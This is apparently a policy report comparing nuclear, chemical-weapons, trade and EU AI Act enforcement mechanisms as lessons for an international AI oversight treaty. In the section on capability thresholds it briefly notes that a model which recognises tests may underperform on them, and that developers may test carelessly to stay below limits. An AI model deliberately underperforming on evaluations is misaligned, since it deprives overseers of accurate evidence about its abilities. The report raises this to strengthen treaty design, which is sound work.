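The last column is a better guide to what the Security Council did next than the size of the majority. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The Council asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on that request. After the second report in 2003, the Council took no action against North Korea for more than three years. It imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb.

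Iran in 2006 was the only one of these cases in which both Russia and China voted for the report. The United States had wanted to report Iran in November 2003, but European governments did not agree, according to PBS (2003). Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate limits on the programme. When those talks broke down in 2005, the Board found non-compliance but postponed the report. In January 2006 the foreign ministers of the five permanent members and Germany agreed that the Board should report Iran and that the Council should wait until March before acting. The Board voted to report Iran days later. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium that July and imposed sanctions in December.

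The referral that worked best followed a deal among the permanent members. The Board's finding gave them a legal and technical basis to act, but the Board did not force them to.

### South Korea and Egypt

The Board can also decline to make a finding. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent, and had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. It had reported neither experiment at the time. In November 2004 the Board's chair expressed serious concern, but the Board made no finding and did not report South Korea to the Council. Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material and experiments with it. The Board discussed that case in early 2005 and took no formal decision.

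Both outcomes are defensible. The quantities were far too small for a bomb, both governments cooperated once the breaches were known, and inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. Reporting such cases to the Security Council might also discourage other states from admitting breaches.

But quantity does not explain why the Board treated South Korea differently from Romania, whose plutonium weighed about a seventh as much. Romania's new government had asked for scrutiny of its predecessor, while South Korea was an American ally that wanted to avoid a referral when Washington was pressing for one against Iran. It is hard to say how much these circumstances influenced the Board, because it meets in private and took no vote. Because non-compliance was undefined, members could treat the cases differently without having to explain why. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls it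 essential to be clear about what the term covers.

An AI agency would face this problem often. Suppose a company reports a training run as 8 × 10^24 FLOP and inspectors later find that it used 1.1 × 10^25, above a limit of 10^25. The discrepancy could be an accounting error or an attempt to hide the run. If the treaty lets a majority of governments decide which it was, the company's nationality will probably affect their decision. If the treaty counts every excess as a breach, the board will send trivial cases to the next body. A treaty could reduce the problem by having the agency's staff make and publish the technical finding, leaving the board to decide only how to respond.

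### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

The finding did not send the case to the Security Council. That required another resolution, as Murphy reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November 2025 the Board demanded access and information by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*. It repeated the demand in June 2026, after a second war had begun in February, and finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA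 Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding itself to June 2026. The September resolution refers to both texts, and the finding is the one from 2025.)

By then the old traces were a minor concern compared with Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to account for it since. Iran said it could not grant safe access to bombed sites and offered verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

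The referral did not produce new pressure from the Council. Russia and China could veto any sanctions (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*), and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the resolution "an exercise in futility". Eight days later, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the expert panel on sanctions against Iran. The draft had 11 votes in favour and 2 abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Russia and China also deny that those sanctions, which European governments brought back in 2025 through a special procedure, are in force.

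Their votes could not keep Iran off the Council's agenda, because that question is procedural. On 27 October the Council agreed to hear Grossi by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* records that the Council had agreed to discuss Iran by the same vote on 9 June. The referral was therefore not needed to get a meeting, and it does not seem to have changed any member's vote on holding one. At the June meeting the American representative complained that two members were holding up a report from the Council's sanctions committee. Such committees work by consensus, so any Council member can delay a case that has already passed through the Board.

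In November 2026 Iran, China and Russia told the Board that inspections could resume fully only after attacks ended and there were credible assurances that none would follow (Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*). Al-Manar is a partisan Lebanese outlet, but the position it reports matches what Iran had said in September. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement that no technical obstacle remained and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

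Iran had a duty to admit inspectors, but its complaint also points to a weakness in the agency. A majority of the Board could find against Iran but could not stop the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, from bombing sites that the agency was supposed to inspect. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which permits attacks on suspected data centres, could create the same problem, because a host that expects to be bombed will not want inspectors to map its sites.

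### The Council's response to Syria and North Korea

Syria is the clearest case of a finding that led to no action. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council that June. The Council discussed the matter behind closed doors in July and took no action. Syria kept refusing the access inspectors wanted. The IAEA made progress only after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024 and a new government agreed to cooperate.

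Permanent members can also weaken sanctions they once supported. In 2009 the Council set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, so removing them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But the panel's mandate had to be renewed about once a year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The panel stopped work at the end of April, while it was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons.

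Russia could end the monitoring alone because the monitors' mandate expired unless it was renewed. It could not end the sanctions alone, since they stayed in force until a vote lifted them. Anyone drafting an AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving the monitors a permanent mandate and requiring a vote to remove them.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries founded their own team to continue the panel's work. The team published its first report in May 2025. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, announced a similar plan for Iran after the veto of September 2026, saying that "blocking UN monitors must not block scrutiny" (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). These teams can publish evidence without Russia's permission, but they have no UN mandate to demand information, and governments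 that distrust Washington can dismiss them more easily than a UN panel.

### Taking chemical weapons investigators out of the veto's reach

During Syria's civil war, Russia blocked a group of investigators, and states found a stronger replacement. The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, had been investigating attacks in Syria since 2014. Its mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to say who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

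The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its first findings. That October Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, two days before the mechanism published a report blaming the Syrian government for a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on poor evidence. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate on 16 and 17 November, the second for only thirty days.

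Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's members, who have no veto. At a special session in June 2018, 82 members voted to give the organisation its own power to name perpetrators. That was 77 percent of the votes cast, above the required two thirds. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign such a task. In November opponents tried to stop the new work by rejecting the OPCW's budget, but it passed by 99 votes to 27.

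In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization. In 2023 the team also blamed the air force for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma. Only the UN Security Council could impose binding UN sanctions, and it imposed none over the attacks.

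Moving the investigators worked because almost every state, including Syria and Russia, already belonged to a treaty that banned the weapons and whose conference decided by majority vote. No such treaty exists for frontier AI. If the Security Council set up an AI inspectorate and a permanent member ended it, the other states would have to negotiate a treaty before they could start again. It would be safer to found the inspectorate by treaty and ask the Council only for help with enforcement.

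### A finding against a leading AI state

The IAEA's Board has never had to decide whether to report a permanent member of the Security Council for breaking its obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five permanent members keep nuclear weapons, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. The six states that the Board has reported to the Council were all much weaker. An AI board would have to judge two permanent members, the United States and China.

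An AI inspection agency's board might still find against a permanent member of the Security Council. On a board of 35 with 12 abstentions, as in the IAEA's 2005 vote on Iran, 12 votes would be enough. Other governments and the public would then know that a majority had examined the evidence and judged it sufficient. Some governments might act on their own, as the European Union did when it sanctioned Syrians over chemical weapons without waiting for the Security Council. But if only the Council could order binding penalties, the accused state would veto them.

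The IAEA's Board can itself cut off the agency's technical help and demand the return of materials the agency has supplied, and the agency can suspend a state's membership rights. These penalties hurt only states that need the agency, so they would have little effect on the United States or China. An AI board would have more influence if its members controlled supplies that the two countries could not quickly replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, and had agreed beforehand to withhold them after a finding.

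## Can a trigger be made automatic?

An agreement to withhold chips or chipmaking machines after a finding would still depend on a board willing to make that finding. Some treaties reduce that dependence with a reverse decision rule, under which a measure goes ahead if members do nothing. Singapore's compromise did this for the International Criminal Court. Three such rules have records worth comparing.

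| Measure | Who starts it | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Any member state | 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote against it within twelve hours |
| Ruling in a World Trade Organization dispute | A member that complains about another | All members present agree to reject it, including the winner |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | A state taking part in the 2015 nuclear agreement | The Security Council votes to keep the sanctions lifted |

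### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the inspection procedure. Suppose Norway suspects that a warehouse in Chile contains nerve gas.

1. Norway sends its request and its evidence to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time.
2. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required details. If it does, preparations start at once.
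3. The council has twelve hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and three quarters of all its members must agree. Norway and Chile cannot take part in the decision.
4. The Director-General notifies Chile at least twelve hours before the team reaches the border.
5. Chile must give the inspectors access, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. The convention's verification annex allows it up to 108 hours after the team's arrival.
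6. The council reviews the team's report. It considers whether Chile broke the convention and whether Norway abused its right to ask. If Norway did, the council considers whether it should pay some of the costs.

If Norway and Chile both sit on the council, 39 members can vote and 31 of them must oppose the inspection to stop it. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least nine members abstain or stay away. If neither state is on the council, at least eleven must do so. A government that doesn't vote because it is afraid to offend either side helps the inspection go ahead.

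No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested an "investigation of alleged use" either, the convention's other formal procedure for suspected attacks. States had instead asked for ad hoc missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

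A government that asks for an inspection has to reveal some of its evidence, and perhaps how it got it. It also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. Syria is a strong counterexample to one possible defence of the procedure, that nobody needs to use it because the threat of inspection deters violations. OPCW investigators blamed Syria's air force for several chemical attacks after the country joined the convention in 2013, but no member requested a challenge inspection.

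The organisation's staff cannot start an investigation themselves. The Director-General told the council in October 2025 that only member states can take decisive action when there are credible allegations of use (OPCW (2025)). The reverse decision rule removes the vote that would block an inspection, but a government still has to request one.

States do use a milder procedure in Article IX, under which the council forwards one state's request for clarification to another, which has ten days to answer. France joined such a request in March 2026 and wrote to the council about it again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Asking for an explanation is an easier step for a government than sending inspectors, but a state with something to hide can give a false one.

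Practical obstacles could also slow an inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where inspectors may enter the country, 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors may use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. An AI treaty with the same voting rule would need more such arrangements, because inspectors would have to know in advance what equipment they could bring into a data centre and which records they could copy. If the treaty left these matters until an inspection began, the host could use up the 108 hours discussing them.

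### Rulings of the World Trade Organization

Since 1995, almost every stage of a WTO dispute has gone ahead unless members agree by consensus to stop it. Under the previous system, a ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. A member that complains about another's trade barriers now gets a panel of experts unless all members agree to refuse one. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's rules on disputes, members then adopt the panel's ruling within sixty days unless they reject it by consensus or one of the parties appeals. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, which members grant unless they all agree to refuse.

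Members could reject a ruling only by persuading the winner not to object, and they have never done so. For more than twenty years, this was probably the closest thing to an automatic system that powerful states had agreed to have used against them. The United States lost many cases and often changed its laws or tariffs in response.

The weak point was the appointment of appeal judges. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats with four-year terms, and three judges hear each appeal. Filling a seat requires an ordinary consensus, so any WTO member can block it. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The last judge left in November 2020.

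The United States weakened the reverse decision rule without changing it. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. Indonesia lodged such an appeal in December 2022, after losing a case to the European Union about its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The losing party can therefore block a ruling, as it could before 1995.

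American officials had reasons beyond losing cases. They complained that the judges missed the ninety-day deadline for appeals, treated earlier rulings as binding precedent and created obligations that members had never agreed to. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism, and the Biden administration continued the blockade. Even so, one member was able to disable a court that about 130 others wanted to restore.

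In 2020 the European Union, China and other World Trade Organization members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. This works between the members that joined, but the United States is not one of them.

An AI treaty could guard against this tactic by keeping officials in office until their successors arrive, or by making a finding final if nobody is available to hear an appeal within a set time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap. If the council's consensus rule covers the appointment of the Director-General, either the United States or China could leave the post empty, and nobody could then make emergency changes.

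### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, without giving Russia or China a veto. Security Council resolution 2231 therefore included a mechanism for this, which diplomats called the "snapback". The UN Security Council (2015) adopted the resolution by 15 votes to 0, with Russia and China in favour.

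Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain the procedure:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on it within thirty days of the notification.
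4. If it fails, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the proposal to keep them lifted. The sanctions also return if the proposal gets fewer than nine votes.

The first attempt to use the mechanism failed because states could not agree on who was entitled to start it. The United States had left the agreement in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most members disagreed, and the Council's presidents took no action. Iran's Mission to the UN later wrote that the Council had "confirmed" that the United States lacked standing, but the Council took no formal decision on this.

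On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (E3, 2025) sent a notification in which each government acted individually. One valid notification was enough, so they may have done this in case somebody challenged the standing of one of them. In its statement, the German Federal Foreign Office cited Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, for which it saw no civilian justification.

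France told the Council that Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019. The three European governments began the agreement's own dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended the deadline indefinitely because they hoped to save the agreement. The resolution did not oblige them to act, and they went to the Council only seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, proposed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September the resolution received four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions (UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). France, Britain and the United States voted against it, but none of them needed a veto because it was five votes short of the nine required. If the same countries had voted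 under the ordinary rule on a proposal to restore the sanctions, it would have had the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

The thirty days also gave governments time to bargain. Britain said the Europeans had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without those conditions. Their proposal failed on 26 September by the same vote of four to nine, with two abstentions. According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions applied again from 27 September.

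Russia's representative told the Council after the second vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). According to Security Council Report (2025), Russia, China and Iran argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the mechanism because they had sided with the United States after it left the agreement, kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and skipped steps in the dispute procedure. Opponents also denied that the Secretariat could declare the old resolutions restored, and a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International calls the Secretariat "strictly administrative".

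The wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans on the main point, because it requires only that a participant "believes" there has been a serious breach. The resolution does not specify who decides whether a notification is valid, and it does not assign that decision to a court.

The dispute then moved to the committee that supervises the sanctions, where decisions need consensus. In April 2026 Russia and China opposed an American request to update the list of people and companies under sanctions, and they rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel of experts (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Disagreement over who should chair the committee also kept the Council from choosing chairs for its other committees. By August the delay had lasted eight months, the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute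 paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

The snapback had restored the old resolutions but not a working system to monitor them. Renewing the expert panel's mandate still required an ordinary vote, which let Russia and China veto it in September 2026. Britain's ambassador, MacIntosh, said afterwards in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the panel would no longer operate but that the sanctions still bound every state. The National reports that her American counterpart accused Russia of sending fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. If that is true, Russia has acted on its claim that the sanctions no longer exist.

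The mechanism still led the European Union to restore its own sanctions within days, and governments that accept the snapback now have a legal duty to enforce the UN measures. But a country that rejects it can keep trading with Iran.

Better drafting could have prevented some of the trouble. Sievers and Daws note that a few sanctions committees have used "negative consensus", under which a decision stands unless every member rejects it. If resolution 2231 had applied this rule to the restored committee and its experts, Russia and China could not have blocked the committee's work on their own, though they might still have refused to recognise the committee.

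The 2015 vote also shows that permanent members will sometimes give up their veto in advance, though they did so for only ten years and over Iran, a country without a veto. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to accept the same default for cases against themselves.

### Compute thresholds

Under all three rules, a government has to act first. An AI treaty could avoid this by making every training run above a compute threshold trigger an inspection automatically. People would still have to set the threshold, revise it as AI developed, and measure each run.

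A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can check it before training starts. For most language models, the computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just below a threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^25 and cross the line.

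An outsider has less information. Suppose inspectors know only that a company used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 25 days. Each chip can theoretically carry out about 10^15 operations a second, but developers get only part of that speed. At 30 percent of it, the run used about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 50 percent about 1.1 × 10^25. Inspectors would need the company's records to tell whether the run crossed the threshold.

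The treaty also has to define what counts as training. A company may use one model to write training data for another, train several models and merge them, or continue training a model that somebody else released. If the rules leave out any of these methods, developers can shift computation to it. The people who write the counting rules therefore have almost as much influence as those who set the threshold.

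A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models below it, and cheaper chips let more companies cross it with models that are no longer at the frontier.

The treaty could lower the threshold automatically, for example by two thirds a year to match the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. This would remove the need for a vote, but somebody would still need the power to correct the rate, because it would be based on a forecast and the threshold would eventually reach models that universities and small companies train.

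An American example shows the effect of that power. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let the Commerce Department revise the threshold. The trigger still depended on the president's support, and it ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Capability thresholds

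A threshold based on a model's capabilities is closer to what governments fear than one based on computation. A treaty might require oversight once a model can help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon, however much computation was used to train the model. Better training methods don't make such a threshold obsolete, but capabilities are much harder to measure than computation.

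| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest check | Before training | During training |
| Evidence | Training plans and chip records | Access to the model and agreed tests |
| Typical failure | The number goes out of date | Testers miss an ability or disagree about the result |

Even a test with a clear pass mark leaves room for choice, and the rule on retesting can matter more than the pass mark. Suppose a treaty treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and a model has a 45 percent chance of completing each one. It will reach 20 about 32 percent of the time. If testers run the test three times, with new tasks each time, the model has about a 68 percent chance of reaching 20 at least once, but only about a 3 percent chance of reaching it all three times.

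The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task at first and succeed when given different instructions, better software tools or more time. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can therefore do so by testing carelessly, without falsifying anything. A model that has learned to recognise tests may also perform worse on them than it could.

In May 2025 the American company Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. A treaty could adopt the same default, a reverse decision rule for evidence, and treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer shows otherwise. This would discourage careless testing, because a developer would gain nothing from an unclear result. The treaty would still need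 someone independent to judge whether the developer had shown enough, whereas Anthropic made that judgment itself.

The two types of threshold work better together. A compute threshold can get inspectors into a laboratory before a model is finished, and capability tests can then help decide what should happen to it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act combines a number with official judgement. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines by comparison with the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

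The first route has a nearly automatic trigger. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) then requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The two weeks begin when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will, so a provider may have to report a training run before it ends. If the provider does not report a model and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

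Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects the argument if the provider has not supported it well enough. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The second route covers models below the threshold. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists that suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons, which are required. The Commission may designate the model under Article 52(4) with or without an alert, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, its test results and its number of users.

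Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may" use its powers to look into an alert, but it does not have to designate anything. The scientists can therefore start a discussion but cannot open a case. This protects companies from mistaken alerts, but it also lets the Commission ignore a correct one, for example because it fears American trade retaliation.

After a designation, Article 52(5) lets the provider ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons and at least six months have passed since the decision. The provider can also sue in the EU's courts, but the designation, and the oversight that comes with it, stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

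Neither the panel nor the Commission appears to have announced an alert or a designation. Article 90 has applied only since August 2026 and an alert could remain confidential, so the lack of public alerts is weak evidence of how the panel will behave. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but a model can be listed without a designation if its provider notified the Commission.

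The rules for changing the threshold use a reversed default too. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Under Article 97, the amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member state governments objects within three months, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can therefore update the number without winning a vote, but it must first decide to propose a new one.

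The consequences are milder than those of most proposed AI treaties. Under Article 55, the provider of a designated model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but can keep training. The Commission can demand access for its own evaluation under Article 92 and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, but each step needs a new decision by officials.

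An international body could copy the notification duty and the panel of scientists, but it would have more trouble copying the courts and fines that make companies take them seriously. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and companies pay because they want to sell in Europe. A government that opposed an AI treaty could tell its companies not to answer the international body.

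### How much should be automatic?

Removing the vote gives a government that wants to protect a developer more reason to contest the decisions that remain. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to visit every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and China wants to keep them away from one in Shenzhen. It could claim that the run was below the threshold, object to the chief inspector's appointment, or delay the visas. If the inspectors got in and found a breach, China could declare the procedure invalid, as it and Russia did over Iran. The United States could do the same for a run in Texas.

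Drafters can make each of these forms of obstruction harder. The treaty can presume that a run is above the threshold if the host withholds its chip records, give inspectors permanent visas, and name in advance the court that will decide whether a notification is valid. A government can still refuse to cooperate, but it has fewer excuses, and other states can recognise the refusal more quickly.

Some discretion is worth keeping. Suppose 200 training runs a year cross the threshold and two of them are dangerous. If a test catches 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, it will flag about two dangerous models and ten safe ones. An automatic halt would stop all twelve, and governments would soon want to leave the treaty. An automatic inspection of all twelve would be much less disruptive and would help show which two to stop. The case for removing the vote is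 therefore much stronger for inspections and demands for information than for penalties or long shutdowns, where a mistake does more harm and somebody should have to defend the decision.

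## Who controls the information a trigger depends on?

Even an automatic inspection happens only if someone reports the training run, test result or accident that should trigger it. A few companies and intelligence services hold most of the information an AI oversight body would need, and they can choose what to share. Governments have influenced older organisations through information, money and appointments, often without casting a vote.

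### Informal governance

Randall Stone's *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008) describes two sets of rules in international organisations. Formal rules, such as voting weights, apply in ordinary times, when staff work with little interference. Informal rules let the most powerful member take over temporarily when it has an urgent strategic interest, which Stone calls informal governance. Other members tolerate this, provided it doesn't happen too often, because it makes the organisation more valuable to the powerful state, which then has less reason to act alone. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* adds that states with attractive outside options cannot commit themselves to rules that hurt them when they care intensely about the result.

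He tested the theory on the conditions the IMF attaches to its loans, such as limits on public debt. His data cover the 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. At each of 2,794 dates, he counted how many of nineteen categories of conditions applied to a country. The monthly average was about six. He then compared the count with the amount of American aid the country received, controlling for its income, political system, debts and other factors.

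If Stone is right, American aid should matter only when the borrower badly needs the loan, because a government would otherwise save the favour for later. His results fit this prediction. Among capable states that were very vulnerable to financial shocks, one standard deviation more American aid was associated with a third fewer categories of loan conditions, or four instead of six in a typical programme. Recipients of American aid were also 39 percent more likely to have a programme approved, while aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference.

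These are correlations, and Stone did not observe American officials asking for each favour. But some other trait of aid recipients is unlikely to explain the results, because it would have to matter only when a country was vulnerable. The finding that countries that voted with the United States at the UN did not get easier terms fits the theory less well. Political scientists also disagree about how much American influence at the IMF is informal and how much comes from formal US voting power.

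In Stone's account, IMF staff negotiate a loan, and the Executive Board then approves or rejects the package without amending it. The members' representatives on the Board don't see the instructions that staff take into the negotiations or the reports they write afterwards. But the American representative routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The secrecy rule therefore favoured the United States, which had other ways to get the information. An AI inspectorate in Washington, staffed largely by people from American laboratories, could have the same problem even if all its members had equal votes.

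### Intelligence, money and appointments

The IAEA has no spies or satellites of its own, so it relies partly on member states for evidence of undeclared sites. Two months before its Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, the Board's members saw American satellite photographs of the suspected nuclear waste sites. In the Syrian case, the United States briefed the agency only in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor. By then Syria had already cleared the site.

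States can also supply bad evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger, and inspectors found within weeks that they were forgeries. A state that supplies evidence may also restrict its use. The IAEA could not give Iran copies of some documents behind the allegations against it, which made the allegations harder to answer. An AI oversight body would need enough technical staff to check a tip, for instance by comparing a suspected data centre's power use with records of chip purchases.

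States can also influence this information through senior appointments. A leaked American cable from 2009 described Yukiya Amano, who was about to take over the IAEA, as firmly on the American side on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. The cable is weak evidence of what he later did, because a new director has reasons to reassure a large donor. The removal of José Bustani shows more clearly that a powerful state can force out an official it opposes.

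Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW in May 1997. According to the tribunal judgment reproduced in Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal*, the members renewed his contract for another four years in May 2000. In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* reports that American officials accused him of mismanagement and "ill conceived initiatives". His defenders believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors there would have collected their own evidence while Washington was making its case against the Iraqi government.

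On 21 March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for the resignation of Director-General Bustani, and the motion failed. The United States then obtained a special session of all members. Its delegation had suggested that the country would withhold its dues, 22 percent of the budget, if Bustani stayed, according to the Sun Journal. The organisation's legal adviser had written an opinion, which Bustani circulated as OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), concluding that the convention did not allow anyone to remove a director-general in mid-term.

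On 22 April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists Britain, Germany, Japan and India among the supporters, and Brazil, China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Mexico as the opponents. France abstained. Dismissal required two thirds of members present and voting, and abstentions didn't count, so 37 of the 55 votes cast would have been enough. The 48 supporters made up only a third of the organisation's 145 members.

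In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani damages. By then, his successor had been in office for almost a year.

In 2002 the United States had Bustani removed as head of the OPCW's inspectorate, although it had no veto there and two permanent members of the Security Council opposed the removal. It needed dozens of other governments to agree, and they might have refused if they had trusted Bustani more or worried less about the budget. An AI treaty could make such a removal harder by requiring the votes of two thirds of all members, which would have meant 97 votes in Bustani's case, and by capping each state's share of the budget.

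### Who declares a threshold crossed

Frontier AI companies hold the models and run most of the tests. They therefore control much of the evidence before any government sees it, and they often decide whether to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

OpenAI classifies its models under its own Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the highest level of risk. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in hacking. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, controlled access to the model and chose when to announce the result.

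Fortune (2026) wrote in late August that Astra had hit a critical safety threshold, although OpenAI had so far only declined to rule it out. Under a treaty, this difference could change when an inspection began. An inspection triggered when the developer could no longer rule out a dangerous capability would have started on 7 August. One triggered when the developer confirmed the capability would have started 25 days later, two days before the release.

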